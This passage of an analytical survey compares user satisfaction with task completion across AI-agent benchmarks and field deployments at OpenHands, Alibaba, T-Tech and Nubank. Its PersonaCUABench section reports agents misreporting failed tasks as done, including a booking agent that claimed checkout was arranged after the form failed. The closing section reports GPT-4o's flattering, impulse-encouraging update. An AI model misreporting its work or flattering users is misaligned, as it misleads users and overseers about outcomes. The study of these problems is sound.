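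Satisfaction rose with completion here, unlike in the blind ratings that Bodhwani and colleagues collected. In every row of the table, fully completed tasks have higher ratings than other tasks, but the two groups' ratings overlap a good deal. On action tasks, using the ratings to tell the groups apart gives an AUC of only 0.62, where 0.5 is chance. The relationship is much stronger when comparing whole agents. With each model's scores averaged over the four kinds of persona, the correlation between completion and satisfaction across the nine models is about 0.95.

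Unlike most customers, the model playing these simulated users still had the original instruction when it gave its rating. It could lower an agent's rating for missing a requirement that the persona had never mentioned, which probably strengthens the link between task completion and satisfaction.

### Completed tasks with lower ratings

The personas gave the top rating to 62.7 percent of the 646 runs that fully completed the task and a 3 or lower to 25.9 percent. With the original wording, 84.1 percent of fully completed runs got the top rating and 9.5 percent got a 3 or lower.

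One explanation is that people want things the instruction leaves out, so an agent can meet every listed requirement and still disappoint them. For example, a practical user wanted a simple dinner made from a shop's buy-one-get-one offers. The agent suggested pork chops or steak, with bacon or sausage. The suggestion met three of the four requirements, but the user rated it 2 out of 5 and complained about getting a list of options.

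But the personas may also have been stricter raters. The model had no persona when it rated runs with the original wording, and it may give fewer top marks when playing a busy manager, even for identical work. Among the personas, young adults gave the top rating to 76 percent of their fully completed tasks and practical users to 55 percent. Having each persona also rate the runs with the original wording would show how much of the gap comes from the rater.

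### Failed tasks that users believed were done

On the action tasks, 800 runs of the personas' requests failed. In 56 percent of them, the simulated users believed that the agent had done what they asked. After seeing what had changed on the site, they believed this in 27 percent.

*PersonaCUABench* gives two reasons why users mistakenly believed at delivery that the agent had finished the task. Some had asked it to stop before the final step, so to them it had finished. In other runs, the agent misreported the outcome. In one, it entered the wrong year for a trip and the passenger form failed, but it told the user in its last message that checkout had been arranged.

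The benchmark separates these causes in 343 runs where the agent failed the persona's request after completing the same task with the original wording:

| What the agent did | Runs | Rating at delivery | Believed done at delivery | Rating after seeing the site | Believed done after seeing the site |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stopped where the user had asked | 138 | 3.69 | 62% | 1.86 | 7% |
| Failed and misreported the outcome | 75 | 3.47 | 55% | 2.63 | 33% |
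| Failed and reported accurately | 130 | 3.13 | 41% | 2.31 | 24% |

Users believed about 180 of these 343 tasks were done. In nearly half of those 180, the agent stopped because the user had asked it to, and in just under a quarter, the agent misreported the result. So a large share of these conversations, where the user was satisfied but the task was counted as failed, involved no deception and arguably no failure.

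Excluding the requested stops, users rated misreported failures 3.47 on average and accurately reported ones 3.13. The gap was nearly the same after users saw the site (2.63 against 2.31), though it should have disappeared if the false claims had caused it. The comparison isn't exact, because the second ratings cover only tasks that change a site. Agents may have misreported mainly when they had completed most of a task, and users may have been rating that progress.

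Comparing models also suggests that misreporting isn't the main reason users believed failed tasks were done. Claude Opus 5.5 misreported 6 percent of its lost action runs and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash 39 percent, but users believed that 58 percent of Claude's failed tasks and 68 percent of DeepSeek's were done. Across all nine models, the two rates are practically uncorrelated.

Misreports still matter to anyone who relies on them. They were more common on tasks that asked for information, where they occurred in 45 percent of the runs that lost points. Rates on these tasks ranged from 12 percent for GPT-6 Astra to 60 percent for Gemini 3.8 Flash.

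### A cautious user and an unsent offer

The difficulty of scoring an agent that stops at the user's request is clearest in a task on a copy of a freelancing site. The original instruction is to hire someone by sending an offer. The simulated user, an older adult who is careful about money, adds the condition that the agent must confirm a fixed price before it sends anything.

DeepSeek V4.1 Flash reviewed the job and the candidates, filled in an offer for $1,800, and stopped. It told the user that it hadn't sent the offer. The checker required a sent offer, so it scored the task as failed. The user rated the agent 2 out of 5 because they still wanted to hire someone.

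MiniMax M3 also stopped before sending the offer, and also failed. This time the same persona gave it 5 out of 5.

In both runs, the checker's verdict doesn't correctly measure how well the agent served the user, since sending the offer would have broken the user's condition. The ratings aren't dependable either. The two agents' drafts and messages may have differed in quality, or the model playing the user may have rated one run against the request and the other against the original instruction.

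Showing users the site makes this worse. When users had asked the agent to stop, their ratings fell after they saw that nothing on the site had changed, because the original instruction called for a change. The AUC on action tasks rose from 0.62 to 0.76 after users saw the site, but partly because they penalized agents for stopping when asked. *PersonaCUABench* therefore uses the first rating, given before users see the site, to measure whether the agent served the user. A second rating could work better if simulated users saw the real state of the site but judged it only against what they had actually asked for.

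A checker can also pass an agent that failed. A young adult wanted a cheap place for a group to stay, and the original task included sending the listing to a group chat. The agent never sent it but passed because the checker tested only the search settings.

### When asking the user helps

An agent could avoid some of these failures by asking the user what they want. *AppWorld-UL* (Chen, Trivedi and colleagues, 2026) presents 516 tasks that require such a conversation. The agent works with simulated versions of everyday apps, including Amazon and Spotify. Some requests are ambiguous, some are impossible as stated, and others need the user's approval. For example, a user may ask to return a shirt and buy a larger one when they have ordered several shirts, the larger size is sold out, or the price has gone up.

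Each simulated user has a fixed list of answers and deflects any question the list doesn't cover. This keeps the simulator from inventing wishes. Chen and colleagues judged only 4 of 312 replies wrong.

When agents succeeded, they had asked all the necessary questions, and 80 to 91 percent of the questions they asked were necessary. When they failed, they had asked 37 to 40 percent of the necessary questions, and 40 to 47 percent of their questions were necessary. The design of the tasks partly explains why agents that asked everything succeeded, because the tasks need information that only the user has. GPT-5.5 completed 78.1 percent of the tasks when it had all the answers in advance, and 12.8 percent when the user refused to answer.

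Agents that asked more questions overall didn't necessarily succeed more often. The share of questions that were necessary is more revealing, because an agent can succeed even after a dozen pointless questions. It suggests that agents that complete tasks also waste less of the user's time, so completion and satisfaction should rise together. But the hardest tasks may cause both unnecessary questions and failures, and nobody rated these conversations.

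*PersonaCUABench* tested whether requiring questions would help by making GPT-6 Astra ask at least one before acting. Its completion on the personas' requests went from 0.434 to 0.421, a change small enough to be chance. With the original wording, completion of action tasks fell from 58 to 47 percent because the simulated user answered with new conditions, such as a year for which the site had no data.

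The two benchmarks differ in how much an agent can gain by asking the user a question. In AppWorld-UL, the researchers wrote the answers to the questions that matter. In the main runs of PersonaCUABench, only 24 percent of agents' questions concerned a requirement that the user had left out, and 78 percent of the replies added details absent from the task. Real customers also change their minds and add conditions, but a model simulating a user may invent conditions more often, and an agent that follows them then fails the original task.

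### Travel plans with hidden preferences

A user may also hint at a wish without stating it. In *UserBench* (Qian, Liu and colleagues, 2025), simulated travelers need flights, hotels, apartments, rental cars or restaurants, and have several preferences for each. A traveler who wants a direct flight might mention a packed schedule. The traveler reveals a preference when the agent asks about a relevant subject, or after several turns without progress.

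The agent searches a set of options and recommends one for each part of the trip. It earns 1 point for the option that meets every preference at the lowest cost, 0.8 for another option that meets them all, and 0 for anything else. An agent that finds the best flight but the wrong hotel scores (1 + 0) / 2 = 0.5. In a second version, the agent can recommend several options for each part, and only the best one counts:

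| Model | Score with one option | Preferences revealed | Score with several options | Preferences revealed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.33 | 27% | 0.71 | 15% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.32 | 30% | 0.67 | 37% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 0.31 | 34% | 0.61 | 42% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 0.21 | 32% | 0.39 | 17% |

GPT-4o more than doubled its score in the second version while learning roughly half as much about the traveler. It could cover more possibilities without understanding what the traveler wanted. The traveler would then have to find the one suitable hotel in a list, and that work isn't reflected in the score.

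GPT-4o's searches were valid 82 percent of the time, but only 28 percent of its messages to the user drew out a real preference. Allowing longer conversations didn't reliably improve the scores. The models tested date from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may ask better questions.

UserBench measures whether the agent's recommendations fit the traveler's wishes, which is closer to satisfaction than whether it produced an itinerary. *AcCoRD* (2026), a benchmark in which users' preferences change, scores completion and fit with preferences separately. An agent that delivers a result before time runs out gets full marks for completion. If the result achieves the goal but satisfies only three of the user's four preferences, its outcome score is 0.75. Both benchmarks assume that a user cares about exactly the listed preferences, so neither measures the user's own opinion of the result.

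### Changing how the agent behaves

*PrefIx* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) kept the tasks the same and varied how simulated users like to work with an agent. It defined 31 preference settings, such as wanting to confirm each step or have the agent collect all information at the start. The simulated user shows the preference through behavior but never states it.

Each of four models worked in two conditions. In one, it received a sample of an earlier conversation and instructions to infer the user's preferences from it. In the other, it got only general instructions. Language models then rated the conversations from 1 to 5 on seven aspects of the experience, including timing, efficiency and mental effort.

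When agents adapted to the user, experience ratings rose by 7.6 percent on average, and a separate rating of how well the agent matched the user's preferences rose by 18.5 percent, from 3.28 to 3.88. The agents also made slightly more of the correct tool calls, so the better ratings don't come only from the agents' manner. For some preferences, though, adapting made tool use less accurate.

The raters were the same four models that served as agents, and they were told what behavior each preference called for. Five volunteers rated 20 of the conversations, and their scores had rank correlations of 0.52 to 0.78 with the models' scores, depending on the aspect rated. That is reasonable agreement for a small sample, but the volunteers were rating conversations they had not taken part in.

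*PersonaCUABench* gives a clearer case of satisfaction changing without a change in task completion. When GPT-6 Astra could read the user's profile, it wrote longer answers for experts on information tasks. The experts' satisfaction rose by 0.34 points, but their task completion did not change significantly. Older adults got shorter answers, which met fewer requirements, and they were no more satisfied. Developers can therefore please some users by adapting the style of the answer, but relying on a plausible guess about what a group wants can also make the work worse.

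### What users gain by continuing

Some people would accept a longer conversation if it led to a better trip. *Task Completion Agents are Not Ideal Collaborators* (Shen, Chen and colleagues, 2025; published in 2026 as *Scaling Collaborative Effort with Agents*) measured how much agents improved a travel plan as the conversation went on. A simulated user who knew the traveler's preferences worked with an agent on TravelPlanner tasks for up to 30 rounds. The researchers used the number of rounds as a rough measure of effort, and the average share of constraints the plan met as a measure of its usefulness.

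Plans improved at first, then stopped improving after about five rounds. These are the results for the simpler of two agent designs:

| Model | Working alone | First draft with a user | Final plan with a user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 0.617 | 0.643 | 0.672 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.572 | 0.396 | 0.441 |
| GPT-4o | 0.518 | 0.483 | 0.479 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.482 | 0.498 | 0.496 |

GPT-4o produced a slightly worse plan with the user's help than it did alone. Claude 4 Sonnet's plan improved somewhat with the user's help, but most of its value was already in the first draft. A customer who worked with either agent for 20 more rounds would have gained little.

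Shen and colleagues also estimated that plan quality in their experiment would have been 18 to 30 percent lower if users had given up after several rounds without progress. Benchmarks in which the simulated user never loses patience can therefore overstate how many real customers would get a good result. However, the number of rounds is a crude measure of effort, since reading a long itinerary takes more work than answering yes or no, and some travelers enjoy planning.

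### How simulated ratings compare with people's

A simulated user can report being satisfied almost regardless of what happens. Wang, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *Human vs. Agent in Task-Oriented Conversations*, collected 1,856 conversations with simulated users and 2,124 with people. Both groups asked an assistant for help with travel, recipes, gifts or learning a skill. They rated its answers from 0 to 2, and outside readers also rated the simulated users' conversations:

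| Who gave the rating | Top score for detail | Top score for practical use |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated users, on their own conversations | 99.7% | 99.7% |
| Outside readers, on the same conversations | 88.9% | 82.8% |
| People, on their own conversations | 68.3% | 59.1% |

The people's conversations involved a wider range of assistants, which may explain some of the difference between the first and last rows, but not the difference between the first two, because those ratings are about the same conversations. The simulated users also gave positive feedback during 99.6 percent of their conversations, compared with 25 percent for people, who mostly gave no feedback.

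Users gave less than the top score for practical use in only about six of the 1,856 simulated conversations. With so little variation, we can't tell whether satisfaction depends on completion. Zhou and colleagues compared simulated customers with 451 people and also found that models overrated the experience.

The ratings in *PersonaCUABench* vary much more, so detailed profiles and goals may help. But varied ratings can still be wrong. Two people rated 990 of the benchmark's results, using the conversation, the answer and the persona's profile. They gave the same score as the simulated user in about 37 percent of cases and came within one point in nearly 80 percent. A one-point error matters because the average ratings for completed and failed tasks differed by only 0.6 to 1.4 points.

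The same two people agreed more closely with a separate LLM judge, which assessed each run from outside the conversation, than with the simulated users. On the personas' action tasks, the judge's scores were barely better than chance at telling completed tasks from failed ones (AUC 0.56). The simulated users' ratings, with an AUC of 0.62, may therefore track task completion more closely than real people's ratings would. Comparing the two people's own ratings with the checked outcomes would test this more directly.

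## What deployed products show

For *How can we assess human-agent interactions?*, researchers from Carnegie Mellon University and All Hands AI collected ratings from users of OpenHands, All Hands AI's open-source coding agent. These users bring their own bugs and projects, so they care about the result in a way that paid participants and simulated users don't. However, few users left a rating, and nobody checked the finished code against a stored answer.

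### How PULSE estimates satisfaction

The study covers more than 36,000 sessions by about 15,000 users. Whenever the agent finished a stretch of work, the chat window displayed a prompt to rate it from one to five stars. The researchers averaged the ratings within each session. Users rated about 5 percent of sessions, which left 1,747 rated sessions with an average of 4.07 stars.

The researchers' method, PULSE, also uses the other 95 percent. A statistical model uses 15 features of the session to predict the rating the user would have given. These features are the tone and number of the user's messages, the kind of task, seven possible failings (such as misunderstanding the request or leaving work unfinished), and five actions in git, the software programmers use to track and share changes to code.

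The best model was a random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees. Its predictions had a correlation of only 0.29 with the real ratings and were off by about one star on average. Three LLM judges that read whole sessions did worse, with correlations of 0.14 to 0.23, and tended to give lower ratings than the users did. The most informative features were the tone of the user's messages and whether the agent had pushed code, meaning it uploaded its changes to a shared copy of the project. A push suggests that some work got done, but pushes alone had a correlation of only 0.12 with satisfaction.

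A technique called prediction-powered inference then combines the few real ratings with the many predictions. For each version of the agent, the researchers:

1. average the real ratings;
2. predict a rating for every session, including the rated ones;
3. subtract the average prediction for rated sessions from the average prediction for unrated ones;
4. multiply this difference by a weight, λ, and add it to the average real rating.

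As a formula:

Estimate = average rating + λ × (average prediction for unrated sessions − average prediction for rated sessions)

Suppose the real ratings average 4.1, the predictions average 4.0 for rated sessions and 3.8 for unrated ones, and λ is 0.5. The estimate is 4.1 + 0.5 × (3.8 − 4.0), or 4.0. If the model always predicts half a star too high, the error appears in both averages and cancels out. The better the predictions match the ratings, the larger λ is. If the predictions are useless, λ is close to zero and the estimate is close to the average rating. To compare two versions of the agent, the researchers subtract one estimate from the other.

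The extra data should make the comparison more precise. The researchers report confidence intervals that were 39.5 percent narrower on average than with real ratings alone, with reductions ranging from 5.5 to 65 percent across four tests.

A 65 percent reduction is much more than such a weak predictor should achieve. With plenty of unrated sessions, the interval should shrink to about √(1 − r²) of its original width, where r is the correlation between predicted and real ratings. For r = 0.29, it should be only 4 percent narrower. A simpler model with a correlation of 0.24 narrowed the intervals by 3 to 6 percent, close to what the formula implies. A reduction of 65 percent would need a correlation above 0.9. A random forest can reach that on sessions it was trained on, because it nearly memorizes them. If the researchers applied it to such sessions, their intervals are too narrow.

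### Models, plans and benchmarks

The researchers randomly assigned each new conversation to one version of the agent. These are the changes in satisfaction, in percent, with 95 percent confidence intervals:

| Change to the agent | Real ratings only | With predictions added |
|---|---|---|
| From Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Claude Sonnet 4 | +3.9 (−4.0 to 11.8) | +5.0 (2.0 to 8.1) |
| From Claude Sonnet 4 to GPT-5 | −7.5 (−13.6 to −1.3) | −6.9 (−11.6 to −2.1) |
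| Showing the user a plan | +5.3 (−0.3 to 10.9) | +3.1 (1.4 to 4.9) |

The gap between Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-5 is 7.8 points in the paper's main text, or roughly a third of a star. Both figures in its full results are slightly smaller. A fourth test changed how soon the agent summarized older messages and found no significant difference.

The researchers conclude that users care more about the quality of the finished work than about how the agent produces it, because changing the model had a larger effect than showing a plan. The real ratings alone don't support that ranking, since they show a bigger gain from the plan than from the newer Claude model, and neither gain is statistically significant. A new model also changes more than the quality of the code, so its effect can't be attributed to code quality alone.

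The comparison with GPT-5 is more informative because GPT-5 beat Claude Sonnet 4 on six of seven benchmarks. The researchers sorted the users' sessions into similar kinds of work:

| Kind of work | Change in user ratings with GPT-5 | Change in benchmark score with GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| Fixing automatic build and test runs | +24.1% | +28.9% |
| Fixing issues in existing code | +7.5% | +1.8% |
| Testing code | +4.0% | +21.8% |
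| Administrative tasks | −4.6% | −0.8% |
| Fixing vaguely described issues | −6.1% | +15.8% |
| Web research | −7.8% | +14.6% |
| Writing code from scratch | −17.9% | +19.0% |

Users preferred Claude for the last three kinds of work, although GPT-5 had the higher benchmark score, but some rows have as few as 35 ratings. The margins of error in the main tests were 6 to 8 points with 150 ratings per version, and they would be about twice as wide with 35. Only the first and last rows show differences in ratings that are probably too large to be due to chance.

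The paper reports a negative correlation between the two columns, −0.18 in one place and −0.11 in another. But the numbers in the table give a correlation of about +0.3, or about −0.35 without the first row. Seven data points are too few to show whether the correlation is positive or negative. In the earlier comparison, between the two Claude models, the reported correlation was 0.66, and users preferred the newer model for all seven kinds of work. A higher benchmark score therefore doesn't guarantee happier users, but there is little evidence that it makes them less happy. These models were also close competitors, unlike the seven voice assistants whose satisfaction ratings correlated at 0.87 with task progress.

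GPT-5's lower ratings may even reflect lower completion in real use. In the rated sessions, the agent pushed code 45 percent of the time with GPT-5 and 61 percent with Claude Sonnet 4. The researchers suspect that users gave up when progress stalled. If so, the model with lower satisfaction also completed a smaller share of tasks, and the benchmarks predicted neither result. Pushes are only a rough sign of completion, because a programmer may push unfinished code or get a useful answer without changing any code.

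### Long conversations and repeated corrections

Users also sent fewer messages with GPT-5, about 14 per session compared with 19 for Claude Sonnet 4, which the researchers interpreted as a loss of interest. But when Claude showed users its plan, they sent only about 13 messages and gave higher ratings, so the number of messages alone is a poor guide to satisfaction.

In another study of real coding requests, users were less satisfied in longer conversations. *Decoding Human-LLM Collaboration in Coding* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) sampled 378 conversations from two public collections of chats. Fixing bugs made up 12 to 15 percent of the work in conversations of two to four turns, rose to about a quarter at five or six turns, and peaked at 71 percent at 14 turns. The researchers conclude that satisfaction falls as people get stuck in a cycle of generating and correcting code.

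A language model, not the users, rated satisfaction in this study by scoring each reply from 1 to 5. People who reviewed a sample agreed with its scores in more than 87 percent of cases. The reviewers treated thanks as a sign of satisfaction and a complaint about an error as a sign of dissatisfaction. Part of the link between error correction and low satisfaction therefore comes from the scoring method, because a user who asks for a correction usually points out an error.

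The same problem affects the study's evidence that satisfaction follows success, because one language model judged both. Conversations that branched into several sub-problems had the lowest satisfaction in their final turn, at 2.8 out of 5, and 94 percent of them contained at least one unmet instruction. The study's conversations also involved older chat models, which, unlike OpenHands, couldn't run code and fix their own mistakes before replying.

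### How companies count a resolved request

A company that runs a customer-service agent has no stored answer for each request, so it needs another way to count successes. One common method is to check whether the customer comes back about the same issue within a few days. Another is to count conversations that closed without a human taking over. Both can disagree with a benchmark's checker, as the customer who wants to fly on May 22 shows:

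| What happens | Checker | No repeat contact | Closed without a human |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent books May 23, says May 22, and she doesn't notice for a week | Failed | Resolved | Resolved |
| The agent can't find her reservation, and she gives up | Failed | Resolved | Resolved |
| The agent correctly refuses to change a basic economy ticket, and she asks again the next day | Passed | Unresolved | Resolved |
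| The agent changes the flight, and she writes again to make sure | Passed | Unresolved | Resolved |

Repeat contact is a more demanding measure than whether a conversation closed, because a conversation may close only because the customer left. But repeat contact is less independent of satisfaction than a database comparison is, because it depends partly on how the customer feels. Someone who distrusts the agent may write again even though the change went through, and someone who has lost patience may never write again.

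### Ratings and resolution in live customer service

Few field studies report both resolution and customer ratings for AI agents. The most useful is *Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), which reports a randomized experiment on Taobao, Alibaba's shopping platform. Alibaba ran the experiment in August 2024, with 647 service workers and 680,676 chats. Four of the researchers work at universities and one works at Alibaba.

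An AI agent handled standard requests for about half of the workers, who monitored it and could take over. The other workers answered everything themselves. About 6 percent of all chats were simple enough for the agent. On those chats, the share of customers who came back about the same issue within seven days didn't change significantly, but the average rating fell by 0.41 points out of 5. A company that looked only at repeat contacts would have concluded that the agent served customers as well as the workers did.

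The researchers then compared the agent's chats with similar ones that people had handled from start to finish:

| What happened in the agent's chat | Share of its chats | Repeat contacts | Average rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent finished alone | 35% | No significant change | −0.86 |
| Software flagged a problem beyond the agent's abilities, and a worker took over | 44% | No significant change | No significant change |
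| Software flagged a frustrated customer, and a worker took over | 9% | +6 percentage points | −0.93 |
| The worker stepped in before any flag | 12% | −3 percentage points (weak evidence) | −0.52 |

When the agent worked alone, its chats were 65 percent shorter and customers didn't contact support again more often, but they were much less satisfied. Wang and colleagues attribute the lower ratings to the agent's communication style, since it seemed to resolve problems just as often. But some customers may have given up on an unsolved problem, which would lower ratings without raising repeat contacts.

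Ratings and repeat contacts both worsened when the customer became frustrated. This comparison is less reliable than the overall result because the researchers chose these chats because the customer was frustrated, while the matched chats with human workers probably included many calm customers. Random assignment supports the overall fall of 0.41 points but not the differences between the rows.

Ratings rose instead in an earlier Alibaba experiment, described in *Generative AI in Action* (Ni, Wang and colleagues, 2026). The experiment included 5,940 human agents, about half of whom could use replies suggested by a language model. Access to the suggestions raised customer ratings by 0.04 points out of 5 but had no significant effect on repeat contacts within three days. Actually using the suggestions raised ratings by an estimated 0.18 points or so. Customers were still talking to a person,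 so the result doesn't show how they would rate an AI agent, but it does show that quicker, smoother service can please customers without solving more of their problems. Among the agents with the best previous ratings, however, ratings fell and customers came back more often.

Company data also include a case in which outcomes improved but ratings didn't. Stoianov, Tsymboi and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from Unreliable Operator References*, describe an agent that their company, T-Tech, built to answer questions about its referral program. In an eight-day randomized test, the company compared it with an older bot that followed scripts. Each version handled more than 17,000 conversations:

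| Measure | Scripted bot | AI agent |
|---|---|---|
| Closed without a human operator | 63.3% | 80.8% |
| Customer came back within 48 hours | 34.1% | 28.9% |
| Experts found an error, in a reviewed sample | 25.9% | 9.3% |
| Messages per conversation | 15.1 | 7.9 |
| Average customer rating | 4.45 | 4.38 |
| Share of conversations rated | 10.1% | 8.8% |

The small fall in ratings was not statistically significant. With more than 1,500 ratings for each version, a large rise would probably have been visible. Customers got answers with fewer errors and about half as many messages, but their ratings didn't rise. One possible reason is that a correct answer can still be bad news, as when a customer learns that a friend's purchase doesn't qualify for a bonus. T-Tech has an interest in showing that its agent works, so the flat ratings are more credible than the reported gains. The agent could only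 look up information, so the test doesn't show how customers would react to one that can change a booking.

Nubank, a company with more than 100 million customers, reports better results for its own agents. *Building Customer Support AI Agents at 100M-User Scale* (Gupta, 2026) covers five live agents that handle matters such as card delivery and debt. According to this account, self-service rates were higher than with earlier versions, and in most uses customers were nearly as satisfied as with expert human agents, with scores within a few percentage points. *Screen Before You Serve* (2026) describes how the company measures satisfaction. A survey after the conversation asks whether customers would recommend the service, and the score is the percentage of promoters minus the percentage of detractors.

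Nubank employees were reporting on their own product, and the self-service rate has the same weakness as other counts of conversations that ended without a human taking over. Like the Alibaba and T-Tech results, these figures are averages for each version of a service, not comparisons of individual conversations.

### People who never leave a rating

Ratings from a small share of customers can misrepresent the rest. Suppose 800 of 1,000 customers are satisfied, and 5 percent of the satisfied and 15 percent of the dissatisfied leave a rating. The company receives 40 good ratings and 30 bad ones, so it sees 57 percent satisfaction when the true figure is 80 percent. At Alibaba, customers rated 15 to 17 percent of chats, more than at T-Tech or OpenHands but still a small minority.

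A comparison between two versions can still be valid if the same kinds of people rate both. Wang and colleagues found that customers responded at similar rates for workers with and without the AI agent, which is reassuring but doesn't guarantee that the same kinds of customers responded.

Prediction-powered inference doesn't solve the problem either, because it assumes that rated sessions resemble a random sample of all sessions. The OpenHands researchers, whose ratings came from nearly 1,000 people, found that unrated sessions were similar to rated ones in failures and tone. But two users can write equally polite messages and hold different opinions of the agent, and the model has no data on the opinions of people who never rate.

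Missing ratings can also distort the link between satisfaction and completion. Customers who notice a failure may leave angrily without rating, while those who don't notice it give five stars, so the data would contain too many satisfied customers with failed tasks. If people mostly rate to complain about failures, ratings would instead seem to follow completion more closely than they do among all customers. People who abandon a product after a bad experience also disappear from its later ratings, so average satisfaction can rise because unhappy users have left.

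Expert review can help identify which customers got the right result, which even a complete set of ratings wouldn't show. At T-Tech, trained assessors read randomly chosen conversations without knowing which version had handled them, and an error counted only if at least three of five assessors agreed on its type. The company reports the assessors' verdicts and its customers' ratings as separate averages. Matching them by conversation would show whether satisfied customers had fewer failures than the rest.

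### When approval becomes the target

Bodhwani and colleagues warned against choosing agents by satisfaction alone, and OpenAI ran into a similar problem when it used approval to train a model. In April 2025, it released an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, and began withdrawing it within days because the new version was too eager to please. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI had added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down votes to the reward signals used in training. In its early assessment, the company said that this and other changes had together weakened the main signal that kept such behavior in check. Before the release, most automatic tests looked good, and a small group of users seemed to like the new version. Some expert testers thought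 its behavior felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it because of the positive response from users. The update was to a chat model, not an agent that makes bookings, so there is no completion rate to compare with the votes.
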